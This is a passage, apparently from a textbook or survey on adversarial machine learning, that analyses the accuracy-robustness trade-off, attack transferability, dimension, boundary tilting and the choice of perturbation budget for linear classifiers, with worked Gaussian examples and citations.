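Robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under any particular attack within the budget, so studying one attack is enough. This attack subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ unchanged. In class +1, it moves the weak features' means from η to −η, which gives them the distribution they normally have in class −1. The reverse happens in class −1.

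We write t for the class that the weak features appear to come from. This class is the true label y without the attack and −y with it. An input is *agreeing* if x₁ = t and *conflicting* if x₁ = −t.

**Step 1.** Let A be the probability that the classifier's answer differs from t on an agreeing input, and B the same probability on a conflicting input. These probabilities don't change under attack, because the classifier sees only the input, and a conflicting input has the same distribution whether it arose naturally or the adversary produced it.

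**Step 2.** Without the attack, an answer that differs from t is wrong. Inputs agree when x₁ is right, which has probability p. So

natural risk = pA + (1 − p)B.

**Step 3.** With the attack, the true label is −t, so an answer that differs from t is right. Inputs now agree only when x₁ is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. So

accuracy under attack = (1 − p)A + pB.

**Step 4.** Multiply the natural risk by p/(1 − p). The result is

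p²A/(1 − p) + pB.

The B term matches the one in step 3, and the A term is at least as large as its counterpart there, because p ≥ ½ implies p² ≥ (1 − p)². The accuracy under attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the natural risk. The natural risk is at most δ, which completes the proof.

When p = 0.95, only 5% of natural inputs are conflicting, but the attack raises this to 95%. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy must follow the weak features on at least four out of five conflicting inputs, which gives the wrong label under attack.

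With p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19:

| Natural accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

Each percentage point of natural accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. The classifier that uses only x₁ reaches the limit in the first row. Other classifiers can fall well short of their limits. For example, the average of the weak features has a robust accuracy of 0.13%, while its limit is 2.6%.

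### Erasing the weak features and reversing them

At ε = η, half the budget in the theorem, the adversary can cancel the weak features' means, which leaves x₁ as the only source of information about the label. No classifier can then have a robust accuracy above p.

Erasing information does much less harm than replacing it with false information, though. To see the difference, consider a classifier that uses both sources, with the score

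2x₁ + (x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀,₀₀₁)/100.

The weak part has mean 3y and standard deviation 1. The signed score therefore has mean 5 when x₁ is right and 1 when x₁ is wrong. The l1 norm of the weights is 2 + 100 = 102, so a budget of 0.03 lowers both means by 3.06. The table compares the accuracy of this classifier with that of the two simpler ones.

| Budget ε | Weak features only | x₁ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
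| 0 | 99.87% | 95% | 99.2% |
| 0.015 (half of η) | 93% | 95% | 96.5% |
| 0.03 (η) | 50% | 95% | 92.6% |
| 0.045 | 6.7% | 95% | 63% |
| 0.06 (2η) | 0.13% | 95% | 12.5% |

At ε = η, the combined classifier has a robust accuracy of 92.6%, close to the maximum of 95%, and a natural accuracy of 99.2%. The weak part is then noise with standard deviation 1, which seldom outweighs the 2 that x₁ contributes, so the trade-off at this budget is mild. At 2η, the weak part contributes 3 to the wrong class on average, more than x₁ can offset. By the theorem, a classifier with 99.2% natural accuracy can then have a robust accuracy of at most 15%.

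### What the theorem assumes

The number of weak features does not appear in the bound, but it determines how small η can be while the weak features still add up to an accurate classifier. A single weak feature would need η = 3 to reach a natural accuracy of 99.87%, and the theorem would then apply only to adversaries with a budget of at least 6. With 10,000 weak features and the same accuracy, a budget of 0.06 is enough.

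Tsipras and colleagues stress that the bound applies even to the classifier that someone with complete knowledge of the distribution would choose for its natural accuracy, so a lack of data does not cause the trade-off.

The noise does not have to be Gaussian, but the proof needs a permitted shift that turns the weak features of one class into those of the other, and errors in the strong feature x₁ that are independent of the weak features' noise. The weak features may be correlated with one another. The strong feature must sometimes be wrong, since at p = 1 it would give a perfect and robust classifier by itself. The proof also assumes that the label stays the same after the perturbation, even though the adversary reverses nearly all the evidence for it.

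Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example where the adversary's shift can't imitate the other class. Every feature equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. With 22,500 such features, their sum has a mean of 450 in class +1 and a standard deviation of about 150, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 can lower the sum by 11,250, but rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up undoes the attack. This robust classifier is nonlinear, and Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier can match it. By his bound, every linear classifier has a robust risk of at least 11% at this budget, however many features there are.

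Nakkiran takes this as evidence that the trade-off seen in practice may come from classifiers that are too simple rather than from the task. The example shows that a trade-off among linear classifiers does not imply one among other classifiers, but it doesn't weaken Theorem 2.1, which also covers nonlinear classifiers. In the Gaussian model, rounding each weak feature to its sign would not defend against a shift of 2η, because the shift gives the features, and therefore their signs, the distribution of the opposite class.

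Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that the overlapping classes are unrealistic. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest training images with different labels were 0.21 apart. The usual perturbation budget is 0.031, so perturbing both images within it can't make them identical. They prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are separated in this way, and conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

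The proof is sound, but the measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' model would pass the same test. Two inputs from opposite classes differ by random noise in 10,000 weak features, and the difference in at least one feature will almost certainly exceed 4, even for the closest pair among a billion. The adversary can close a gap of only 0.12, and the theorem still applies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation between the images in a data set doesn't guarantee separation between the distributions behind them. Samples can be far apart even when the class means are very close together.

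### Why separately trained classifiers fail together

An attack *transfers* if it was designed against one classifier and also fools another. In this model, the shift of −2ηy depends only on the class means, and it gives each class the other's distribution of weak features. So any classifier that uses only the weak features and has natural accuracy a has accuracy 1 − a after the shift. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier's weights or even whether it is linear.

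Ordinary training leads classifiers to depend on these features. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a linear support vector machine trained on unlimited data, with p at most 0.975 and η at least 4/√d (0.04 for 10,000 features). All the weak features get the same weight. If two had different weights, swapping them would leave the expected loss unchanged, since the features have the same distribution. Averaging the original and swapped weights couldn't raise the loss and would reduce the l2 penalty, so unequal weights can't be optimal. The combined contribution of the weak features also outweighs that of x₁ almost every time. The resulting classifier is more than 99% accurate on natural data and less than 1% accurate at ε = 2η.

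With limited data, classifiers make different mistakes about the weights, and attacks transfer less completely. Suppose two people each collect 1,000 examples with η = 0.03 and d = 10,000, and each uses the average of yx_j over the examples as the weight on weak feature j. About 17% of each classifier's weights then have the wrong sign, yet each classifier has a natural risk of only about 2%. With a budget of 0.06, the error rate of the second classifier depends on what the attacker knows:

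| Attack follows the signs of | Error rate of the second classifier |
|---|---|
| The second classifier's own weights | 99.8% |
| The true class means | 98% |
| The first classifier's weights | 74% |

When each classifier is trained on 10,000 examples, nearly all the signs are right, and the attack copied from the first classifier also causes about 99.8% errors. More data makes the classifiers more alike, so an attack designed for one works better on the other.

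Some of this holds without the Gaussian assumption. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) consider two linear classifiers trained on independent samples from the same distribution. Under mild conditions, a single direction very probably moves most of the training inputs of both classifiers across their decision boundaries (with the sign reversed for the other class). But the inputs may have to move any distance, so the result doesn't guarantee that a small budget is enough. Charles and colleagues also note that the most obvious attack, which moves inputs along one classifier's weights, may have no effect on another classifier.

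*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* tries the class-mean attack on handwritten digits.

The perturbation in the 2017 paper moves every pixel by 0.3 in the direction given by the sign of the difference between two classes' average images, without using any model's weights. Accuracy on the ten digits fell to 2% for a linear model and to 66% for a convolutional network. The two models therefore share a weakness on this data set, though it affects the nonlinear network less.

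Classifiers that rely on different features may not be fooled by the same perturbations. The same paper adds an artificial signal to images of 3s and 7s by giving two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this signal, but a quadratic model relies on it. Small perturbations still fool both models, but the ones that fool one model don't fool the other.

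Ilyas and colleagues tested the shared-feature explanation on neural networks. They perturbed images until a standard network assigned them to a different class, relabelled the images with that class, and trained five network architectures on them. Some architectures then classified ordinary test images more accurately than others. The original network's attacks also transferred more often to those architectures, as expected if they pick up the same non-robust features.

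For attacks to transfer, the classifiers must also receive these features in the same form. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on raw pixels transferred between image classifiers, while attacks on the networks' internal representations showed little or no transfer. In the Gaussian model every classifier receives the same d features, but two networks can arrange their internal features differently. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that must represent more features than they have internal dimensions, so that changing one feature disturbs others. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

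This mechanism can produce adversarial examples even when the data has no weak but predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that some adversarial examples don't directly use such features, and proposes measuring them separately from those that do.

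## Diagnosing whether high dimension causes the fragility

A common explanation for the fragility of linear classifiers is that they have too many features. The argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. In their formula, the adversary changes the score by εmn, which grows with the number of features n if the average weight size m stays the same. They called this "accidental steganography" because the classifier responds only to the pattern that matches its weights, however faint that pattern is compared with everything else in the image.

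The expression εmn is right, but a large shift only does harm if the score is small by comparison.

### The objection that the score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score is a sum over n features, as is the change an attack makes to it. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, both grow in proportion to n and their ratio stays the same.

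One test of whether high dimension causes the fragility used interpolation to enlarge images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 pixels to 200×200, which gives 51 times as many pixels. Random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel was added at both sizes. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at either size. Raising the error rate to 99% took a perturbation with an l2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of pixels gives about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels didn't help the adversary.

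Their other test used artificial images of 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. An adversary has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and has to turn black into white to reach the other class with equal confidence. A person would also change their answer after these changes, so Tanay and Griffin say that this classifier has no adversarial examples, even though it has 10,000 inputs.

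### Separating the two effects

The robust risk formula shows what each side gets right. Divide the mean signed score by the l1 norm of the weights and call the result ε₀:

ε₀ = w·μ / ‖w‖₁.

This is the break-even budget, at which the attack exactly cancels the mean score and the robust risk is 50%. We can then write the two margins as

natural margin = ε₀ × steepness

robust margin = (ε₀ − ε) × steepness,

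where the steepness is ‖w‖₁/√(w′Σw). It measures how quickly the margin falls as the budget rises.

The break-even budget ε₀ is a weighted average of the class means. Each feature counts in proportion to the size of its weight, and its contribution is negative if its weight and mean have opposite signs. Adding features doesn't by itself raise or lower this average. With equal features of mean η, ε₀ is η and the ratio of attack to signal is ε/η. For the weak features in the running example at a budget of 0.3, this ratio is 2, whether there is one feature or 400.

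The number of features, k, affects the steepness, which is √k/σ for independent features with standard deviation σ and equal weights. Adding features therefore only makes the likelier outcome more certain, whether that is a correct classification or an error.

An accurate classifier can fail at a tiny budget only if it is very steep, which can result from either high dimension or very low noise. For example, a natural margin of 3 with a break-even budget of 0.03 requires a steepness of 100. Ten thousand independent features with variance 1 can produce that steepness, and so can a single feature with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

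Tanay and Griffin's argument also depends on the features' contributions mostly having the same sign, since otherwise the score doesn't grow as fast as the attack's effect. If the signs are random, the typical score grows only as √n, while the attack's effect still grows as n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) describes this situation for a single untrained neuron connected to all d pixels. The usual random starting weights have a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the spread of the score constant as d grows. Their l1 norm then grows as √d, and so does the attack's effect. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they didn't allow for the weights getting smaller. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the argument geometrically. When the weights point in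 a random direction in a high-dimensional space, a typical input lies close to the boundary relative to its own length.

Training at least partly aligns the weights with the class means, which makes the contributions agree. How far the untrained case applies to trained weights depends on how much of their random component remains. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the dependence on dimension persisted in neural networks after training but weakened with stronger regularisation, which penalises a model's sensitivity to its inputs.

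### Correlated features and copies

Real features are seldom independent. Suppose that the 400 weak features, still with mean 0.15 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.1 with one another. With all weights equal to 1, the sum has mean 60 and variance

400 × (1 + 399 × 0.1) = 16,360,

compared with 400 when they are independent. The standard deviation is about 128, so the natural margin is 60/128 = 0.47. At a budget of 0.3, the attack subtracts 120 and the margin becomes −0.47.

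| 400 weak features | Break-even budget | Steepness | Natural risk | Robust risk at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.15 | 20 | 0.13% | 99.87% |
| Correlation 0.1 | 0.15 | 3.1 | 32% | 68% |
| Exact copies | 0.15 | 1 | 44% | 56% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the 400 features together predict the label about as well as ten independent ones. Adding more features barely lowers the natural risk, because averaging doesn't remove the noise they share. Even with an unlimited number of features, the natural risk would still be 31.8%. A classifier that uses exact copies of one feature has the same natural and robust risk as one that uses that feature alone.

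The enlarged digits behave like the last two rows. An interpolated pixel nearly repeats its neighbours. A 3 is hard to tell from a 7 mostly because handwriting varies, and neighbouring pixels share that variation.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar result for every kind of classifier. It enlarges each digit by replacing every pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels, and measures perturbations by their l2 norm. Every classifier on the original digits is vulnerable with probability at least p at budget ε if and only if every classifier on the enlarged digits is vulnerable with probability at least p at budget bε. Since the same change per pixel has b times the l2 norm in the larger image, resolution makes no real difference to how robust the best classifier can be.

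For linear classifiers with an l-infinity budget, the reason is that we can turn any classifier on the copies into one on the original features by summing its weights over each set of copies. The scores stay the same and the l1 norm can't increase.

But copies do allow a badly chosen classifier to be much less robust. Take one feature with mean 2 and variance 1, copied four times. The weights (3, −2, 1, −1) add up to 1, so they give the same score as a weight of 1 on the original feature, with a natural risk of 2.3%. But their l1 norm is 7, so an attack with a budget of 0.3 reduces the margin by 2.1 and raises the risk to 54%, compared with 4.5% for the single weight under the same budget.

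*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* reports that ordinary neural networks were far more fragile on enlarged digits than on the originals, but Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, a support vector machine, was not. The difference may arise because the networks kept weights that cancel, whereas a support vector machine penalises the l2 norm of its weights, which favours equal weights on identical pixels. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, which suggests that ordinary training, not the higher resolution, caused the extra fragility.

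The same paper compares two data sets of nearly equal dimension. Each digit enlarged to 56×56 has 3,136 input values and each CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, yet classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

With a fixed l2 budget, copies of a feature can help, because the adversary has to spread the same budget over more features. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) studies data in which a few hidden factors determine many observed features. If the observed features carry the hidden signal strongly enough, the additional risk from an l2 adversary goes to zero for the classifier with the lowest natural risk.

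### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to a decision boundary that lies close to the data. Natural inputs usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Putting extra weight on one of the low-variance directions hardly changes a classifier's predictions on natural inputs, but it tilts the boundary towards the data, so that a small step in that direction crosses it.

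They measure the tilt as the angle between the weights and the line joining the two class means. In one calculation, the variance in one direction is a million times smaller than in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the predictions. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) relates the angle to robustness. When the classes are balanced, the average signed distance from the inputs to the boundary is half the distance between the class means, multiplied by the cosine of the tilt. This relation holds whether the inputs have two dimensions or thousands.

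In the extreme case, the data don't vary in some direction. Pixels at the edge of a handwritten digit image are always blank, so a classifier can give them any weight without changing its predictions on natural images. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) uses this to build deliberately compromised classifiers of 3s and 7s, which perform as well as the original on natural images but become more fragile as the extra weight grows.

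Suppose a classifier gives the strong feature of the running example a weight of 1 and gives each of 100 pixels that are always zero a weight of 0.1. The blank pixels don't change the mean or variance of the score, so the natural risk remains 2.3%. But they raise the l1 norm from 1 to 11, which raises the robust risk at a budget of 0.3 from 4.5% to 90%. One blank pixel with a weight of 10 would have the same effect, because the increase depends on the total weight added, not on the number of pixels.

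Such weights can also arise by accident when gradient descent starts from random weights. A feature that is always zero has no effect on the loss, so training never changes its random starting weight. Suggala and colleagues prove that the trained classifier can then have the lowest possible natural risk but a high adversarial risk.

A penalty on the l2 norm removes weight from completely blank pixels, but it doesn't necessarily stop the weight vector from tilting towards directions with a little variance. Tanay and Griffin (2016) replaced 5% of their half-noise images with pure noise, so some labels were impossible to predict. With a suitable penalty, the weight vector tilted by 3°. Without one, the classifier fitted every training image, including the pure-noise ones, and its weight vector tilted by 87°, so barely visible perturbations could fool it. Both classifiers had 10,000 inputs, so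 dimension can't account for the difference.

On the real 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from 4° to 83°. The test error was lowest at an intermediate tilt and rose again as the classifier started to fit noise in the training set.

The penalty also depends on the units. After Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to have the same variance, the best classifier had a test error of only 1.2% but a tilt of about 86°. Rescaling makes a nearly constant pixel vary as much as any other, so a moderate weight on the rescaled pixel corresponds to a very large weight on the original pixel.

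*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* isolates the effect of low variance in a Gaussian model. It fixes how closely a classifier's weights match the true ones, then varies which directions the remaining weight lies in. Attacks that leave the true score unchanged succeed more often when that weight is in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones.

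### Two strong features are enough

Tilting can occur with only two features, without blank pixels or overfitting. For example, suppose two features have class means 1 and 0.8, variance 1 and correlation 0.99. With a budget of 0.2, both are robust features, since each mean is at least four times the budget.

The weights with the lowest natural risk are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, which here gives (0.208, −0.190). The classifier subtracts the second feature from the first, even though the second is a good predictor on its own. Because the two features share nearly all their noise, subtraction removes most of it. Their unweighted difference has a mean of only 0.2, but its standard deviation is 0.14, compared with 1 for each feature.

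But the adversary can lower the first feature and raise the second, which moves the difference by 0.4, twice its mean.

| | Natural weights (0.208, −0.190) | Equal weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed score | 0.056 | 1.8 |
| Loss to the adversary | 0.080 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.033 | 1.995 |
| Break-even budget | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| Natural risk | 4.7% | 18.3% |
| Robust risk at ε = 0.2 | 76% | 24.1% |
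| Tilt | 81° | 6° |

The equal weights are only a simple comparison. Using the first feature alone gives 15.9% and 21.2%, which is better on both counts.

The effect depends strongly on the correlation, and 0.99 is extreme. The next table uses the weights with the lowest natural risk at each correlation, scaled so that the first weight is 1.

| Correlation | Second weight | Natural risk | Robust risk at ε = 0.2 |
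|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 10.0% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14.5% | 20.3% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| 0.9 | −0.36 | 15.2% | 26.2% |
| 0.95 | −0.63 | 13.4% | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | −0.91 | 4.7% | 76% |

The second weight becomes negative when the correlation exceeds 0.8, the ratio of the two means. Above that threshold, the classifier uses the second feature mainly to measure the noise in the first, and the robust risk rises as increasing correlation lowers the natural risk.

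Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilting that improves accuracy from tilting that only fits noise in the training set. They suspected that adversarial examples in deep networks come from the second kind, in which case better regularisation might remove them. The pair is an example of the first kind, since its weights are exactly optimal for natural risk, and more data would not make them robust. Ilyas and colleagues show in a Gaussian model with an l2 budget that robust training can turn a classifier's gradient back towards the line between the class means.

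Tilting doesn't fully explain the fragility either. In the running example, the weights w = μ lie along the line between the class means, so the tilt is zero. The robust risk at a budget of 0.3 is still 94%, because the weak features' means are smaller than the budget.

### When no linear classifier can be robust

In both examples, other weights would have been much more robust. Sometimes no such weights exist. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* bounds the average l2 distance from an input to the decision boundary of any linear classifier. If the classes are equally common, the intercept is zero and every input lies within a distance M of the origin, then

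average distance ≤ ½ × (distance between the class means) + 2M × natural risk.

The bound follows from the mean signed score, which is at most ‖w‖₂ times half the distance between the class means. The distance to the boundary uses the absolute value of the score, which flips the sign of every negative score. Each negative score is at most M‖w‖₂ in size, so flipping it adds at most 2M‖w‖₂. The fraction of inputs with negative scores is the natural risk, so the flips raise the mean by at most 2M‖w‖₂ times the natural risk. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ gives the bound.

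The paper's example uses images that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. The average images of the two classes differ only in brightness, so a linear classifier has to rely on brightness. With d pixels, half the distance between the class means is a√d, and no perfectly accurate linear classifier can have a larger average distance to the decision boundary. If a is 0.1/√d, this limit is 0.1 at every image size. For 2×2 images, a quadratic classifier that detects the direction of the line has an average distance of 0.71. The paper therefore attributes the fragility to classifiers that are too inflexible for the task, rather than to the number of pixels.

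The bound is rather loose on real images. For handwritten 4s and 5s scaled to length 1, half the distance between the class means was 0.14, and a linear support vector machine had an average distance of 0.08. For photographs of airplanes and cars, the figures were 0.06 and 0.04. But the classifiers' training errors of 4.8% and 14.5% add 0.10 and 0.29 to the bound. The bound therefore allows much more robustness than either classifier had, and it is most informative for tasks that a linear classifier can solve almost perfectly.

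Under l-infinity perturbations in the Gaussian model, the break-even budget is a weighted average of the features' class means, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The largest mean is 2 in the running example and 1 for the correlated pair, so a robust classifier exists in both cases and the fragility comes from the weights. If all the means are below ε, no choice of weights gives a robust classifier.

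### Reading the cause from a table

We can find out what makes a particular classifier fragile by calculating each group's signal (its contribution to the mean signed score), its loss to the adversary and its variance. The rows below use a budget of 0.3, except for the pair, which uses 0.2. The weak features have weights of 0.15 in both rows.

| Group | Signal | Loss | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
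| Strong feature, running example | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 400 weak features, independent | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 400 weak features, correlation 0.1 | 9 | 18 | 368 |
| Correlated pair, first feature | 0.208 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| Correlated pair, second feature | −0.152 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| 100 blank pixels | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If a group's signal is positive but smaller than its loss, and its weights have the same signs as its means, then the means are too small relative to the perturbation budget. This is true of the weak features, with or without correlation.

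A negative signal means that the classifier is using a feature against its own evidence, usually to cancel noise. The covariance between the groups confirms this, since the pair's cross-term of −0.078 removes nearly all of the 0.079 sum of the two variances. Listing the two features separately matters here because, as a single group, they have a signal of 0.056 and a loss of 0.080, which looks just like a weak feature.

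If a group has a loss but no signal and no variance, setting its weights to zero lowers the robust risk without changing natural accuracy.

We can test whether the number of features matters by removing half of a group and recalculating the risks. For a classifier that uses only independent weak features, going from 400 features to 200 raises the natural risk from 0.13% to 1.7% and lowers the robust risk from 99.87% to 98.3%. If the features have a correlation of 0.1, halving their number changes each risk by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

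## Choosing what the adversary may change

Whether a classifier counts as robust can depend almost entirely on ε. In the running example, the weights w = μ have a robust risk of 3% at ε = 0.1 and 94% at ε = 0.3. Neither value of ε follows from the formulas, so the choice has to be based on knowledge of the data and the attacker.

### Setting the budget

The smallest sensible budget is the sensor's precision, which Goodfellow and colleagues used for 8-bit images, but an attacker has no reason to keep changes within the rounding error.

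A larger budget might cover every change that people fail to notice. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, compare the size of a change with the noise in the data. Their artificial images have 361 pixels, each with noise of standard deviation 1, so the noise has a typical l2 norm of 19. A random change with a norm of 5.7, which is 30% of the noise norm, is hard to see. A budget of 0.3 per feature in the running example is the same fraction of the noise.

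For l-infinity budgets, they compare ε with the largest noise value in any single feature instead. This seems too generous to the adversary. In the running example, the largest noise value is typically about 3. Only one feature in 401 reaches it, but the adversary could move all of them that far. Even the strong feature has a mean of 2, so no classifier could then do better than guessing.

People may also notice a directed change much more than a random one of the same size. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that would turn each of 100 handwritten digits into a different digit. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit.

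| Largest change per pixel | Automated changes that succeeded | Manual changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network was proven to keep the original label on 87% of test images at a budget of 0.4. On the altered images at that budget, it agreed with people only 60% of the time for the automated changes and 12% for the manual ones. The proof was correct, but the budget was large enough to allow changes that made the original labels wrong. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that the algorithm used in earlier work to generate such images doesn't label them correctly. This doesn't affect the success rates in the table, which come from human labels.

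A smaller ε doesn't fully solve the problem, because some digits are one short stroke away from another digit, while others can change a lot and stay readable. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always ranks label-preserving changes as smaller than label-changing ones is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure, one could classify any input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

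In security, the budget can instead be based on what an attacker can change. A spammer can easily reword a message but can't easily change how long ago someone registered the sending domain. The domain's age should then have a budget of zero, whether or not people would notice a change in it, and the formula with separate budgets applies.

### Rescaling the features

Suppose we multiply feature j by a positive constant c_j and divide its weight by c_j. Every score stays the same, and so does the natural risk. But if the budget is still ε in the new units, the loss to the adversary becomes

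ε(|w₁|/c₁ + |w₂|/c₂ + … + |w_d|/c_d).

In the running example, multiplying the 400 weak features by 10 reduces their weights from 0.15 to 0.015, and the loss at a budget of 0.3 falls from 18.6 to 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4. The robust risk appears to drop from 94% to 0.16%, although the classifier gives every input the same label as before. The drop occurs because the attacker has lost nine-tenths of their power over the weak features. Raising the budget for those features to 3 restores the original loss and risk.

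The same thing happens when someone standardises the features, dividing each by its standard deviation, and then picks one ε for all of them. A pixel with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a standardised budget of 0.1 can move by only 0.001 on the original scale. If the attacker can move every pixel by 0.1 on the original scale, the right standardised budget for that pixel is 10.

### Has the input changed class?

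In the running example, an adversary with a budget of 0.3 makes the weak features of a class +1 input look like those of a class −1 input, so it is debatable whether a classifier's output of −1 is an error.

With independent features of variance 1, the log odds in favour of class +1 are 2μ·x, which is twice the score. The average attacked input from class +1 has a score of −5.6, so the odds are e^11.2, or about 73,000 to 1, in favour of class −1. The input isn't quite typical of that class, since its strong feature is still around 1.7, but the weak features outweigh it. Someone who saw these values and didn't suspect an attack would be right to answer −1.

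Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort definitions of adversarial risk by whether they compare the prediction on the altered input with the original prediction, the original label, or the correct label of the altered input. The three definitions agree if the classifier was right on the original input and the change is too small to affect the correct label. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have no universally agreed definition.

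Robust risk uses the original label, which makes most sense when the label is a fact about where the input came from. A malicious program is still malicious after its author disguises it, and a filter that lets it through has failed. The odds of 73,000 to 1 don't justify the filter's decision, because they apply only if nobody tampered with the features. A practical reason to use the original label, given in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), is that we usually have no labels for altered inputs.

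For images, the label is usually whatever people see, so one can justify keeping the original label by showing that people still give the same answer. This argument works for the attack on 3s and 7s at a budget of 0.25, but the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues shows that it can fail for other changes of similar size. People can also make mistakes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) shows that an altered image can fool a hurried viewer, where an answer is wrong if it differs from the label people gave the clean image.

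The remaining option is to count only changes that preserve the correct label, as Suggala and colleagues proposed. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gives a similar definition, under which a classifier that always gives the correct label has no adversarial examples. The two definitions differ on inputs the classifier already gets wrong. Suggala and colleagues treat these as ordinary errors, while under the 2025 definition, leaving such an input unchanged counts as a successful attack.

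Diochnos and colleagues prefer to compare the prediction with the altered input's correct label, whether or not that label has changed. They show that even under this definition, when inputs are random strings of n bits, an adversary can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50% by changing about 1.17√n bits. For 10,000-bit inputs, that is about 117 bits.

### Counting only changes that keep the label

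The true direction v is the weight vector of the classifier with the lowest natural risk. With independent features of equal variance, v = μ. The odds between the classes depend on the input x only through v·x, so a perturbation δ orthogonal to v (v·δ = 0) leaves the odds unchanged.

For any number ν (nu), such a perturbation satisfies

w·δ = (w − νv)·δ,

because the extra term is zero. The score therefore can't move by more than ε‖w − νv‖₁, whichever ν we choose. The smallest of these limits is the tightest, and linear programming duality shows that the adversary can reach it:

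label-preserving loss = ε × (the smallest value of ‖w − νv‖₁ over all ν).

This replaces ε‖w‖₁ in the formula for robust risk. If w is a positive multiple of v, the loss is zero. So the naturally optimal classifier has no adversarial examples of this kind, however large the budget is.

The table applies the formula to three classifiers in the running example at ε = 0.3. The uneven classifier gives the strong feature its usual weight of 2, but gives half of the weak features a weight of 0.25 and the other half 0.05, instead of 0.15 for all.

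| Classifier | Natural risk | Robust risk, any change | Robust risk, label-preserving changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = μ | 0.016% | 94% | 0.016% |
| Uneven weights | 0.08% | 91% | 40% |
| Strong feature only | 2.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The adversary attacks the uneven classifier by moving the 200 overweighted features against the label and the 200 underweighted ones towards it, each by 0.3. This leaves the balance of evidence between the two classes unchanged, but the overweighted features lower the signed score by 15 while the underweighted ones raise it by only 3, so it falls by 12. The errors in the weights hardly affect natural accuracy, but an adversary can exploit them.

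The restriction does not help the strong-feature classifier, because the adversary can lower the strong feature by 0.3 and keep the true score unchanged by raising each weak feature by 0.01. This example also shows why we have to minimise over ν. Subtracting the part of w along v leaves a vector with an l1 norm of 9.9, but the smallest value of ‖w − νv‖₁ is 1. For an l2 budget the two calculations agree, so the loss is ε times the length of the part of w orthogonal to v.

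The restriction reverses the ranking of the first and last classifiers. But no allowed change can increase the first one's risk, because we used its own weights to decide which changes count. The same applies to the correlated pair from earlier, whose naturally optimal weights have a robust risk of 76% under the usual definition and 4.7% under this one. So the restricted measure can reveal badly estimated weights, but it can't show whether the optimal classifier depends on features that an attacker can fake.

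### Strong-adversarial examples and consistent attacks

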